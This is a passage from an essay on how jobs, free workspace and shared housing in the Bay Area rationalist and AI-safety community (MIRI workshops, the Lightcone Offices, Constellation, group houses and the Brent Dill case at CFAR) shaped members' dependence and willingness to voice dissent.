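He was open about his main doubt, saying repeatedly that he thought the risk was lower than the staff believed. Someone from MIRI told him that his questions showed he didn't really understand it. Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris wrote to say that MIRI didn't want to go ahead with him "right now".

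When Milchior published his account, Shlegeris wrote a reply and showed it to him before posting it. Shlegeris agreed that the workshop had settled the matter and thought this was reasonable. He considered Milchior smart and a good programmer, but had guessed in advance that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI straight away. He saw the invitation as a gamble that hadn't worked out. Shlegeris thought he had warned Milchior that the week would be awkward, and Milchior acknowledged that he might have forgotten. Shlegeris also thought that "as honest as possible" was a bad description of circling, but he didn't defend the awkwardness and said he wished he knew how to do better.

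The two men agree that the workshop was part of a job application, that it decided the outcome, and that this was uncomfortable. But Milchior suspected he failed because he wasn't convinced of the danger, while Shlegeris thought he lacked the background. These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, because most people who have read enough to have the background were drawn to the subject by finding it convincing. A better test would be an applicant who knew MIRI's arguments thoroughly and rejected them. An employer may reasonably prefer people who believe in the work, but a guest who doesn't know whether the staff are judging her background or her beliefs has good reason to sound more persuaded than she is.

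Milchior had almost nothing to lose by leaving, since he lived in France and his friends were elsewhere. He still held back because he hoped to get a job, which shows that a benefit can influence people before they receive it.

Milchior may have been unusually uneasy. One regular at Bay Area gatherings replied that he too had often tried to ignore how much a party might affect his job prospects, but thought most guests managed this better and enjoyed themselves. Edward Kmett, a programmer who worked with MIRI, had been to eight or ten of these workshops and used them to practise explaining AI risk to sceptical computer scientists. Kmett already had a reputation among programmers outside the field, so he depended much less on the impression he made there. Milchior was glad he had gone, and said he had written the account he would have liked to read beforehand.

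Another applicant had the opposite problem of too little contact with MIRI. In *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work*, the applicant describes applying early in 2020 and getting a list of ways to impress Shlegeris. They worked through eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a language for checking proofs. Shlegeris said he was impressed, but two months later MIRI had stopped hiring because of the pandemic, and he promised to get in touch when it resumed. Shlegeris left MIRI that year, and when the applicant tried again, an automatic reply in his name sent them back to the first quiz. According to the applicant's later post, *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* (2022), nobody ever got in touch. Someone who had spent four days with half a dozen MIRI employees could have written to one of the others.

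### Jessica Taylor's years at MIRI

Jessica Taylor finished a master's degree at Stanford and chose a research job at MIRI over a higher-paying offer from Google. She worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. Four years after leaving, she published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). She had kept quiet until then largely out of fear, and found it easier to write after Zoe Curzi published an account of her own time at Leverage Research.

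Taylor's work, friendships and housing were all tied to the community, a combination that Milchior saw only briefly. Most of her social life was there, and she spent much of it on "debugging", in which people helped each other find and fix psychological obstacles. Some of her most important friendships, including one with a housemate, grew out of this. She and others drifted away from old friends and family, who didn't understand why the work mattered so much. She also says the research was fun, some of it was the best she has done, and many of her current friends come from those years.

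Taylor recalls that in 2017, leaders at MIRI and CFAR came to expect human-level AI much sooner, and MIRI became very secretive. Researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who would put them in touch with anyone doing something similar. People also discouraged Taylor from publishing her own estimate of when AI would arrive, because they thought open discussion of the question among rationalists would make it come sooner.

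This rule would make it harder for a sceptic to know whether she was alone. Six of the eight doubters at the imagined dinner earlier chose to say nothing, but a MIRI researcher who thought the secret work was going badly could not discuss it with the person at the next desk, even if both wanted to. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, said that the internal secrecy concerned her more than anything else in Taylor's account. She could accept restricting certain secrets to some employees, but thought this went much further. Another commenter pointed out that people who do classified government work live under similar rules. The comparison is fair for the rules themselves but fits Taylor's life as a whole less well, because a defence contractor's friends and housemates don't usually work on the same problem or share the same fears about it.

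Taylor doubted that human-level AI was close, and says that people tried hard to change her mind. One person in the community told her that she must think she was better at "meta-rationality" (roughly, judging how well people reason) than Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was indignant when he read this, and said that the second half of a short book he had written was about not arguing in exactly this way. Taylor agreed and added a note to her post. The episode shows that a leader's stated principles may do little to help a junior researcher when someone else uses his standing against her.

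Ben Pace, who worked on the LessWrong website, had noticed the same mood. He thought there were good arguments for expecting AI soon, but he also thought many people had become frightened because their leaders seemed frightened, "like a herd". His remark is useful support for Taylor because he accepted much of the reasoning she doubted.

### What Taylor saw and what she concluded

In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic episode after taking psychedelics to try to fix several psychological problems at once, and she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. In a second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), she argues that MIRI contributed to the episode. An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread. Her job involved thinking about how AI might cause suffering on an enormous scale, and she felt unable to discuss this with most people because they might treat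 the ideas as dangerous. Her account is good evidence of what frightened her, but it is much harder for her, or anyone, to know how much each thing contributed to her illness. She names many other influences, including her reading and her friends.

Several conversations in her two posts need the same care. Some involve Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, and Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who had become its critic. Taylor says that in 2017 Vassar gave her more helpful information than anyone else.

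| What Taylor reports | What she concluded | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Soares told her that the pieces needed for human-level AI were probably already available, wouldn't explain further, and encouraged her to work it out. | She was supposed to pretend to have dangerous knowledge in order to join an inner ring. | Soares said he hadn't meant that this was very likely, and hadn't expected either of them to find a working design. |
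| Salamon complained that Vassar was making a colleague "downvote Eliezer in his head". | Salamon wanted everyone to agree on who the leader was. | Salamon said years later that she was worried about bias, because Vassar's influence lowered people's opinions without raising any. |
| Soares was unhappy that Vassar was talking to MIRI's employees. | Leaders were threatening her access to outside criticism. | Soares said he had meant someone else, and Taylor couldn't remember who had told her it was Vassar. |

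Taylor's conclusions could be right, but an innocent explanation fits each case about as well. The last row is the weakest because it seems to rest on a claim from someone she can't identify.

Soares replied publicly to her first post. He thought Taylor was "truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalls them", said he had valued her work, and was sorry it had ended badly. He hesitated to criticize her account, in case other people concluded that their old bosses would turn up to argue with them. But he felt she had misunderstood him in several places. For example, Taylor had written that he said "we" must follow a particular plan for using AI to save the world. He answered that it was only his best concrete idea so far, that he had never been very confident in it, and that by "we" he meant humanity. He said their conversations at MIRI had regularly gone wrong in this way. Taylor linked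 to his corrections and told him his sympathy made her feel better.

This is a considerate exchange, but neither of them mentioned that Taylor depended on Soares for information. She could still ask colleagues to explain his general views, as researchers in most offices can when they keep misunderstanding a boss. But *Occupational Infohazards* identifies Soares as the executive who connected people working on similar projects, so she had to rely on him for news of her colleagues' research at a time when, by his own account, the two of them were talking past each other.

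### Colleagues and critics

Other employees remembered a more relaxed place. One started dating someone from OpenAI while working at MIRI, where many people strongly disapproved of OpenAI's founding. Nobody pressed this employee to end the relationship, and the partner was welcome at MIRI's events. A man who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI said that his experience was very unlike Taylor's, though he didn't think this made hers false. He objected to people treating "MIRI/CFAR" as one thing, and said that spending a hundred hours with one CFAR instructor could be nothing like spending them with another.

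Staff also disagreed about whether the work cut them off from outsiders. A pseudonymous account of CFAR described team members who felt that friends and family could no longer understand them and who looked down on outsiders as "normies". Another CFAR insider said this matched "zero percent" of their experience. Taylor said nobody had stopped her from seeing people outside the community. She thought the pressure was softer and came partly from the same habit of looking down on "normies". She also had no trouble with excessive hours, although she remembered Soares telling her that work-life balance was overrated.

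Many readers objected more to Taylor's comparison with Leverage than to what she said about MIRI. She had written that most of what people found bad at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. A friend of Curzi's replied that Leverage was much worse, and worse in kind, and that Taylor was using someone else's story to strengthen her own. The friend said Curzi approved of this reply. Another critic pointed out that Curzi, unlike Taylor, had signed an agreement not to speak badly of Leverage and had had almost no free time. Salamon welcomed Taylor's post, but in an exchange with another reader about five points of comparison, she agreed that Leverage was broadly worse on those.

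Taylor had said she didn't want to argue about which was worse, but she also wrote that Leverage had handled people's strange psychological experiences better. That is a ranking, and an odd one to publish so soon after Curzi's account. The critics were right about hours and legal pressure. Her comparison is stronger where she describes how friendships, home life and self-improvement all mixed with work.

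The most influential reply came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist blogger. He blamed the breakdowns Taylor described mainly on a circle around Vassar, which he said had encouraged people to distrust MIRI and CFAR and to take psychedelics. Vassar disputed this. After they spoke, Alexander added that Vassar might not have been central to the group, though he still suspected that some of Vassar's ideas had played a part. Taylor answered that before she talked much with Vassar, she had already used psychedelics and felt that something was wrong at work.

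Her post had a score of more than 200 before Alexander commented. By the time she wrote her follow-up, the score had fallen to 61 and his comment had 382. Readers may have thought he had supplied something important that she left out. The result is still uncomfortable for anyone thinking of speaking up, because much of the discussion had moved from MIRI's secrecy to Taylor's friends and the causes of her illness.

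The two sides still agree on a good deal. Soares did not question her sincerity, and critics of the secrecy rule and people who thought it normal both assumed it existed. Alexander and Vassar agreed that a cluster of related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the rationalist social network. None of this establishes that MIRI caused the psychoses.

The dispute about Vassar is also relevant to the advice that members should have a second community. Taylor did find other people to talk to, and says that joining them and leaving the old circle were part of the same process. But the new group was small, and many of its members were critics of the institutions she was leaving. She could discuss her doubts about MIRI with them, but she had few friends who had no stake in the question.

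### Life after MIRI

Taylor doesn't regret choosing MIRI and doubts that Google or a university would have been better for her mind or her career. Since leaving, she has found it easier to talk to people outside the community, including strangers.

By 2022 people were coming to MIRI by other routes. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa describes joining a three-person team there that September and later taking on two more people from the MATS training programme. His time at MIRI ended in September 2023.

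Another researcher contracted full time for MIRI until the same month. MIRI held that its own research was hard and unpromising but that everyone else's was worse. After a year there, the researcher agreed with the first part but wasn't sure about the second. They set aside the rest of September to decide, and were still working on the question two months after their deadline. By then they dreaded sitting down to work and were avoiding people because they were embarrassed to have so little to show.

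The researcher later drew a sensible lesson from this. It is good to understand a view properly before rejecting it, especially when people you respect hold it, but after enough effort you should be able to say that it still makes no sense to you and move on. Otherwise you can only agree or keep investigating for ever. This is the burden of proof that Banerjee noticed at Columbia, except that the researcher felt it without anyone asking for an explanation.

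They got unstuck by applying for whatever would teach them useful skills. In January 2024 they flew to London for ARENA, a course in machine-learning engineering, where they happily worked ten-hour days. Explaining their half-formed ideas to new people there turned those ideas into a project. They then led a small team through SPAR, a part-time research programme. That summer they got a job at the Software Engineering Institute, a largely Pentagon-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helping the American government prepare for AI security incidents. They again can't say much about their work.

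The researcher found a good job outside the community within a year of leaving MIRI, but got it through two of the community's own training programmes. Someone with technical skills can leave one AI safety organization without losing much, as long as the others remain open to them. This case doesn't show what happens to someone who leaves the field altogether.

AIRCS did not return after the pandemic. In 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the research it had begun in 2017, and it later ended the programmes for which it had been recruiting. Salamon gave this as the main reason the workshops stopped. MIRI has since turned mostly to public communication and policy. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the world should stop building more powerful AI.

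CFAR ran few public events for about five years and began offering its general reasoning workshops again in late 2025. Someone involved since its early days has written that a four-day workshop often helps, but that living in that atmosphere for weeks or months can do harm, which they failed to foresee in 2013. They explained that people need ordinary work to test whether the changes they have made to themselves are any good.

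## The Lightcone Offices: free workspace by invitation in Berkeley

AIRCS workshops lasted only a few days, but at the Lightcone Offices in downtown Berkeley, people working on AI risk could see one another every day for months, over free meals. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization that runs LessWrong, opened the offices in August 2021 and closed them in March 2023. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, and Ben Pace, who managed the offices, then published their messages to members explaining the decision, under the title *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023). They are unusually frank about how the free desks affected the people who had or wanted one.

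### Who got in

Lightcone first wanted to find out whether anyone would come, so it rented office space from WeWork and had it running within three weeks. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices in all, including guests and people who came only for parties. ES and Vaidehi, two local effective altruists who wrote a guide for newcomers in the summer of 2022, reported that about 40 people worked there in a given week and about 140 had access.

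Members got a place to work, meals and the right to bring guests. Three organizations had their main office there, and trainees from MATS came for two and a half months at a time.

Pace spent much of his time deciding whom to admit. As he describes in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (Pace, 2023), he would read some of an applicant's public writing and then ask a couple of references he trusted. Many references were surprisingly honest. He would not let a vague, anonymous warning alone bar someone, because people could easily abuse such a rule. He therefore admitted the founders of Nonlinear for a short visit, which led to a long investigation.

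Pace let in people whose work on extinction risk Lightcone respected, and people in good standing in effective altruism and longtermism, such as those with a major grant or widely read research. He kept out anyone who had broken an important norm, for example by lying or committing sexual assault, and anyone whom many members would find frightening or very unpleasant to work beside. During the last year he chose mostly on good standing, and found himself admitting people whose work did not impress him. When a commenter pointed out that Lightcone could filter as it liked, Pace replied that it was trying to support the whole EA community and couldn't decide alone who belonged to it. He also made a point of welcoming people with few connections, such as the first effective altruist from some country.

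Asking trusted people about a stranger is an easy and sensible way to judge her, but it mostly measures what insiders already think of her. It also gives members a reason to stay on good terms with anyone who might be a reference. ES and Vaidehi warned that the criteria were not always clear and that rejected applicants might never learn why. Someone who doesn't know why others were rejected can't tell which opinions are safe, and may well be more careful than she needs to be.

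Because Lightcone turned people away, a desk there was also a mark of approval. Habryka later wrote that the arrival of Lightcone and of Constellation, the other large AI safety office in Berkeley, had made the local inner circle much worse. Even though he ran one of the two offices, he worried about being left out of something important. He also gave in to strong pressure to exclude interesting people who were a little socially awkward, which he later thought was probably a terrible mistake.

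### What each place cost

The offices cost about $70,000 a month in rent, $35,000 in food and drink and $5,000 in contractors' time. Lightcone's own staff put in time worth roughly another $75,000 a year. Together that makes about $116,000 a month. The subsidy per person depends on whom one counts:

| People counted | Number | Monthly cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 40 | $2,900 |
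| Weekly users plus guests (30–50% more) | 52–60 | $1,900–2,200 |
| Everyone with access | 140 | $830 |

The first row is the best estimate for a regular member, assuming roughly the same 40 people came every week. It is well above the $1,600 to $1,800 a month that ES and Vaidehi quoted for a single room nearby. Lightcone admitted that it paid about 1.5 times the rent it needed to, partly so that it could leave at short notice. At the cheaper rent, a regular's share would fall to about $2,300. Lightcone also rented a second floor for five or six months. A staff member later estimated that the offices cost around $3 million in total.

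A place in the offices may have been worth more or less to a member than Lightcone spent on it. She could have worked at home for free, but she would have missed lunch with dozens of people in her field. In the formula for the cost of dissent, the desk and the food were fairly easy to replace, but regular contact with those people was not.

### Why Habryka and Pace closed the offices

Some of their reasons were about how people in this circle thought and behaved. Many AI safety researchers had told Habryka that they found it hard to think clearly there, and thought better after leaving Berkeley or keeping their distance from the core of the community. He did not know whether their work had improved. He wrote this in October 2022, before FTX collapsed, so it can't have been a reaction to the scandal.

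When a commenter on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* asked what the mechanism was, someone who was apparently Habryka blamed a strong, high-stakes but ambiguous status hierarchy. The writer felt a great need to adopt certain views and display "good judgement" to operate in the Bay Area, and said this had got harsher since FTX's collapse because there was less money and more projects were in danger. Habryka also reported that several influential people had privately asked him to delete LessWrong posts, on subjects including whether OpenAI took AI safety seriously, or to threaten their authors with moderation. None of these people had first posted a comment arguing with the author.

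Pace complained about deference and careerism. He thought anyone who showed some intelligent thought soon became a "great researcher" for newcomers to learn from, although he believed fewer than a dozen people had done really great work. One person joined the offices to look for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano" (Christiano is another prominent AI safety researcher). When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted, they admitted they didn't know much about him, but said a colleague often used the phrase. Another member often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was curious about some research or trying to work out what got rewarded, because the questions sounded so similar.

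Both men may have been mourning an older and smaller community. Habryka suspected this of himself, noting that people who feel alienated as their surroundings become more professional often invent fancy reasons for preferring the old ways. Pace was disappointed that the offices had not drawn people closer together. With a few exceptions, members invested little in one another, and few new collaborations began. Soon after the opening, he felt that nobody would commit fully to the place, partly, he thought, because an office covers only part of people's lives. Someone worried about dependence would see that limit as an advantage.

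Time was another reason. Lightcone was renovating a hotel elsewhere in Berkeley, and Pace thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week at the offices, ideally half, to know how they were going. He also found it hard to experiment with an office because people rely on it. He would have preferred to get to know the MATS trainees at a four-day workshop like AIRCS and then support fewer of them. Money mattered less. A colleague of Habryka's expected that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, would have kept paying.

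Habryka's main reason for closing the offices was doubt about the whole field. He had seen them as supporting a community that was roughly on track to solve important problems, but by early 2023 he feared that the community was doing harm. He believed that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably brought dangerous AI closer. These doubts would have been a reason to close the offices even if everyone in them had been thinking clearly, so the closure alone is not evidence that free workspace clouds people's judgement.

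### Users and commenters who disagreed

A MATS trainee who spent a summer there wrote that being able to talk to so many researchers had more than tripled their rate of learning. They were comparing the offices with a place where nobody else worked on the subject, and an office that charged its members but had the same researchers might have helped as much. Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three resident organizations and 13 other members for about 45 minutes each, and learned of several good effects of the offices.

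One commenter didn't see how most of Habryka's list related to an office. They asked how free desks would lead anyone to found another AI company, when people there had seemed to oppose speeding AI up. They also thought an analysis that looked only for harms was likely to find that the harms outweighed the benefits. This is a good objection to the argument about the field as a whole, but a weaker one to the worries about status, since Lightcone chose who got in.

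Another commenter disagreed with Habryka's claim that a really substantial fraction of AI safety researchers were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate. The commenter guessed 10–20%, and said that most of those people were open about it.

A different critic thought the offices were a waste of money, and calculated that $185,000 a month could support 50 people doing AI safety work in Europe. The $185,000 mistakenly counts a year's staff time as a month's. At the correct monthly cost, the same reasoning gives about 31 people, which is still three times the benefit the critic credited to the offices. A member of the Lightcone team replied that people will take free money and make a show of pleasing whoever gives it, so finding 50 takers is much easier than getting 50 people to do something hard. The same worry applies to free desks, which the team member thought were worth offering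 only where good teams were already working.

Someone who had worked there almost from the start advised anyone opening a similar space to favor people who want to understand how agents work over those who want to reduce AI risk. Another commenter strongly disagreed, saying this would tie the space to one research approach.

Members had eight weeks' notice. According to one commenter, the resident organizations raised the money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same funders who supported Lightcone. One of them, FAR, opened a shared workspace called FAR Labs in downtown Berkeley that March. It ran at cost or a slight loss and aimed to fund itself entirely from members' fees. Established organizations could therefore replace the offices easily. An independent researcher with no grant may have found it harder, though none of the comments describes such a case.

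### Charging for Lighthaven

The hotel that Lightcone had been renovating became Lighthaven, a campus of seven buildings. When it opened for general bookings in September 2023, Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* gave a typical price of $100 to $250 per person per day, with better terms for projects Lightcone thought were good for the world.

Early in 2025 someone asked why Lightcone was putting so much into a second venue, Lighthaven, after deciding that the first might have done harm. Habryka answered that Lighthaven charges for most things, which made the incentives and social dynamics "a lot less weird and sycophantic". It also mostly hosts events, and only 10 to 20 people work there permanently, including Lightcone's staff, while more than 100 had more or less permanent access to the old offices. He added that Lighthaven chooses its guests more carefully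 and mixes more with neighbouring communities.

There are good reasons to believe him about the flattery. A member of the old offices who annoyed the managers could lose something valuable, while Lightcone lost nothing if she left. A group that takes 50 people to Lighthaven for a weekend at $200 a day each pays $20,000, and can spend it at a hotel next time. In Hirschman's account, this threat of exit gives a complaint its force. But Habryka changed the prices, the number of residents and the mix of guests at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from charging. He can also notice flattery more easily than the absence of people who can't afford to come.

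Many people who use Lighthaven don't pay for it themselves. MATS, for example, has held its programme there. A trainee on such a programme has little reason to flatter Lightcone, but good reason to please the people who selected her and might recommend her for a job.

Discounts also bring back some of the old judgement about who deserves support. In Lighthaven's price list, copied on the online reference site Longterm Wiki, Lightcone urges people to get in touch if the cost is a problem and warns that it may charge more to customers whose alternatives are expensive. But losing a discount matters less than losing a free place. Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, charges $5,000 a month for a four-person office, or $4,000 if the work is "mission-aligned". Losing that label would cost each person $250 a month, about a twelfth of the subsidy to a Lightcone regular. Mox still selects its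 members, and a researcher with no salary or grant would struggle to pay even the lower price. People who can afford to pay are therefore less dependent on their host, but those who can't are shut out unless someone else pays for them.

Lightcone still relies on donations. In a fundraising appeal from December 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that Lighthaven had cost about $3.6 million that year and earned $3.2 million, so donors covered about 11% of the cost. The whole organization needed about $2 million in donations for 2026 and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. One of its main remaining supporters, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has strict rules on conflicts of interest. Historically, about half of the fund's grant advisers could not recommend money for Lightcone, and Lightcone attributes this to its many friendships with them.

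### Getting into Lighthaven and Constellation in 2026

Organizers can inquire about holding retreats, workshops and other events at Lighthaven through its website, according to a March 2026 copy preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Lighthaven*. Individuals usually get in by joining one of these events or a residential programme. Some programmes charge a fee; for example, 41 writers paid to spend November 2025 there and publish a blog post every day.

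In 2022 Constellation was the harder of the two Berkeley offices to get into. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, ran it mainly for staff of particular organizations, including Open Philanthropy, CEA and MIRI. It had no application form. Constellation is now an independent nonprofit with several public ways to get in. By June 2026 more than 200 people a week were working there, according to its job advertisement *Program Coordinator (UX)*, up from more than 100 a year earlier.

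Full-time AI safety researchers can apply to Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* for a stay of three to six months. It covers travel, housing in Berkeley, weekday lunches and dinners, and an office open day and night. The fellowship accepts referrals and pays no stipend, though staff may help applicants who need money. People newer to the field can apply for the *Astra Fellowship*, which pays $8,400 a month for five months. Constellation also runs a residency for generalists and an incubator for new organizations, and offers continuing access to "select individuals and teams". Its staff assess membership applications for "fit and theory of change". A theory of change is an account of how someone's work is supposed to lead to a good result.

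A stranger therefore has a much better chance of getting in than in 2022. But a fellow can now get a room, meals, colleagues and sometimes a salary from one institution, which is more than the Lightcone Offices gave most members. Visiting fellows may stay for no more than six months in any two years, so they know when they will have to leave and can plan for it. The limit helps less if a fellow hopes for a job at the end. Dozens of past participants have gone on to safety work at AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. Constellation tells applicants that people often describe their work over lunch and soon start working with someone at the table. A fellow who has begun to doubt that her research is useful would have to decide how much of that doubt to share in these conversations.

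Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor at Cornell, says on Constellation's website that Constellation is the only place that has felt like the team he always wanted to belong to. He has a job and colleagues at Cornell whatever people in Berkeley think of his opinions, while a fellow who gave up a job and a flat to come has less to go back to.

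## Shared houses in the San Francisco Bay Area

Someone in a group house who falls out with a colleague may still have to live with them, whereas a member of the Lightcone Offices could go home in the evening. Moving out means searching for a room in one of the most expensive rental markets in America. Yet some people have left these houses far better able to look after themselves than when they arrived.

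*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Ozy Brennan, 2025) covers groups that helped their members and groups that harmed them. Brennan interviewed ten people with ties to groups in or near the rationalist community, and also talked to people who remembered its early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. People who avoid reporters will often talk to a friend, so the article has details that an outsider would probably have missed. But most of the interviewees are anonymous, and interviews with ten people from one writer's social world can't show how often such groups go wrong. One interviewee suspected that rationalist groups are no more dysfunctional than others, only more interesting to read about. No former member of the Zizians, a loose group with alleged links to six violent deaths, has described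 life inside it, so the group can't be used in that comparison.

### Benton House

In 2009 the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, began housing volunteers at Benton House in Santa Clara, at the southern end of the Bay Area. Brennan calls it the first rationalist group house and says its purpose was to recruit talented young rationalists.

An early advertisement, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, supports this. Anna Salamon, who later led CFAR, wrote it late that year. Fifteen LessWrong readers had spent the summer in a big house, working on projects about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and the institute now wanted people all year round. Salamon asked for applicants who could get things done, took rationality seriously and cared about reducing the risk. Skill at mathematics or management would help, as would an interest in "forming strong communities".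 The institute paid for food, a room and, if necessary, a flight, but gave no other stipend.

Salamon said that working with these people had transformed her world, and invited newcomers to think about their long-term paths in life. She knew that able people had held back from applying because they doubted their ability. She wrote that such timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it", and asked them to let the institute decide whether to reject them. This was kind to shy applicants, but it also treated hesitation as a moral failure. Under the terms, a fellow without savings could live comfortably in the house but be unable to afford a deposit on a room elsewhere.

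People who had been to the house recommended it. A Swedish software developer spent five weeks of holiday there, then came back mainly to look for a programming job in the area, and seemed to have found one. The developer wrote that fellows didn't have to share the institute's beliefs and that the others would discuss any disagreement as thoroughly as anyone could want.

Mike Blume stayed much longer. He told Brennan that he had been coming out of a very depressed and dysfunctional period and that the house gave him a big lift. When he was tired in the morning, he reminded himself that the whole future of the observable universe depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program, but he now thinks nobody can keep motivating themselves that way forever.

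Brennan describes Blume as depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community. *Travel diary, days 38-47*, by his fellow resident xuenay, includes an interview from about 2010 that complicates the claim that he was unemployed. Blume told xuenay that before coming to the house he had been studying for a doctorate in particle physics at Santa Barbara. He was already a well-regarded LessWrong author when Salamon passed through town and proposed a meetup. The next day she talked to him about existential risk. She argued that with billions of lives at stake, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome was like saving millions of people. He asked the physics office for a leave of absence and moved to Santa Clara for the summer. By the time of the interview he was no longer a PhD student.

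The arithmetic is correct, since a thousandth of nearly 7 billion people is nearly 7 million. But nobody could know that one graduate student had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the difference. If his chance was one in a billion, the same calculation gives about seven lives, which is still a good reason to act but a much weaker reason to give up a doctorate within days.

At the house Blume helped with an economics paper, found that others were better at it, and then took over a lot of the computer support. Only Salamon could drive the house's one car, which had a manual gearbox, so Blume got his first licence at 24. He and the founder of a small start-up wrote software on their laptops in the sunroom, and the founder helped him look for a permanent job. He enjoyed cooking one pot of food for ten people, and was glad not to worry about dinner when someone else cooked. He planned to earn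 enough as a programmer to feed and house two or three interns. He became a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health nonprofits.

Blume's move closely fits Lofland and Stark's account of conversion. He was unhappy and at a turning point, he got to know a committed member, and then he lived with the others every day. But while he lived there he also gained a driving licence and a trade, both useful outside AI safety. These raised the value of his outside alternatives (*a*) in the formula for the cost of dissent. He needed the house less each month, whereas the sect's converts became more dependent on their group.

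He is only one resident, and he is still on good terms with the community. Someone who left a degree for the house and never found a job might describe it differently. In the autumn of 2010 the institute told readers that November would be its last month in the house and that it was moving the programme to a larger place in Berkeley.

### Black Lotus and Brent Dill

Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert. Its leader, Brent Dill, had moved into a rationalist group house in Berkeley in 2014. According to Brennan, the camp used several shared frameworks meant to help members ignore social conventions and take charge of their lives, including one based on the roleplaying game *Mage: The Ascension*. Members thought Dill understood the framework best, which gave him a lot of control over them.

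Three people published accounts of Dill's behaviour in September 2018. In a detailed statement the following year, CFAR called the allegations credible and said it believed he had routinely manipulated the people around him and had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two partners. CFAR's statements don't include a reply from him.

Former members also said that when a follower objected to something he had done, he asked several others to talk to her. Even if three told him he was in the wrong, he would send the fourth, who agreed with him. This works even for a leader with little support. If each of four followers has a one-in-four chance of taking his side, there is a 68% chance that at least one will. The objector hears from a friend who sincerely thinks she is mistaken and never learns about the other three.

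Dill also taught that people outside the camp were selfish and deceived themselves about their motives. Whenever members admired an outsider, he explained how that person was exploiting someone. One interviewee considered this the worst harm of Black Lotus, worse than the violations of sexual boundaries or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust people again. It would also have made leaving look pointless, since a member who believed him had no reason to expect better friends outside.

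Dill convinced some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If that was true, any amount of time and money they spent on curing him was worthwhile. Like the argument that brought Blume to Santa Clara, this reasoning multiplied a small chance by an enormous benefit. But Blume could see whether his code ran and whether anyone would hire him. The people caring for Dill depended on him to produce the benefit, and he could always say that he was still depressed.

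Some members remember the camp fondly. One had been stuck in a dead-end job for years when Dill told him that he was smart and could be in charge of building the camp. He led a team of a dozen, worked sixteen-hour days, and was good at the job. Another said that when Dill wasn't there, Black Lotus produced beautiful experiences that he still cherishes. The members could evidently run the camp and enjoy each other's company without Dill, and his approval would have mattered less to them if they had known that sooner.

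### What CFAR got wrong

Dill's standing also came from outside the camp. According to CFAR, he took part in two of its workshops, worked or volunteered at three more events, and attended two reunions and at least three parties. He made friends on the staff and said openly that he was seeking these friendships to raise his social standing. He told several employees that he wanted to take "control of CFAR", which they mostly understood as an unwanted offer of help. Some had doubts about him and kept him out of particular events, but CFAR had no consistent policy, and nobody searched online for his old writings, which might have revealed that several earlier communities had expelled him.

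In 2017 CFAR let Dill help at a summer programme for high school students. He invited one of the students, a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, and persuaded a staff member to ask the camp director for permission. Other staff stepped in to stop it, though the student had already decided not to go. The student does not believe the invitation did any harm. CFAR stopped inviting Dill to youth programmes, and later said it should have banned him from everything.

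In January 2018 a former partner of Dill's took her allegations of abuse to a panel that CFAR had set up to decide who could attend its events. The panel was one CFAR employee and two outside volunteers, and CFAR had not equipped any of them to investigate abuse. In April the panel recommended against banning Dill. Its report left out the allegations to protect privacy, so CFAR's leaders followed the recommendation without learning from the report that anyone had alleged abuse. They later wrote that the report had largely read like a press release for Dill, and that they should have noticed this.

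When the public accounts appeared that September, the panel emailed a number of people in the community, naming the accuser and wrongly stating that the accounts contained nothing new. Anyone else who had spoken to the panel in confidence now had reason to worry that it might reveal their name too. CFAR apologized, provisionally banned Dill and disbanded the panel.

CFAR knows of no serious harm that came directly from its dealings with Dill. But many people told CFAR that they had met him at its events or trusted him more because they saw him there. His former partner had to ask an organization to exclude a man whose friends worked for it. Her chances were poor even if nobody was corrupt. The panel members had already heard his version of events, and their report repeated it almost word for word.

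One reader later complained that CFAR had seemed to disclose as little as possible. The full account's lead author replied that the writers had spent many hours checking their work for bias. A critic then granted that the account was candid, but pointed out that it had taken six months, although CFAR must have known from the start that Dill had volunteered there and had friends on its staff. CFAR changed its rules on hiring, admissions and conduct, and made it easier for staff to veto an invitation. The critic doubted that the changes had worked and suggested that an outsider might review them. This seems reasonable, since the people who failed earlier were judging a friend.

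### What women told TIME in 2023

For the best-known press report on the wider social scene, TIME interviewed more than 30 people who were or had been effective altruists or who lived among them. Seven women described misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Much of it had allegedly happened in the Bay Area, where members worked together, lived together and slept with one another. Many of the women asked for anonymity because a few people and organizations controlled the jobs they wanted. TIME checked their accounts against messages and documents, and with people they had told at the time.

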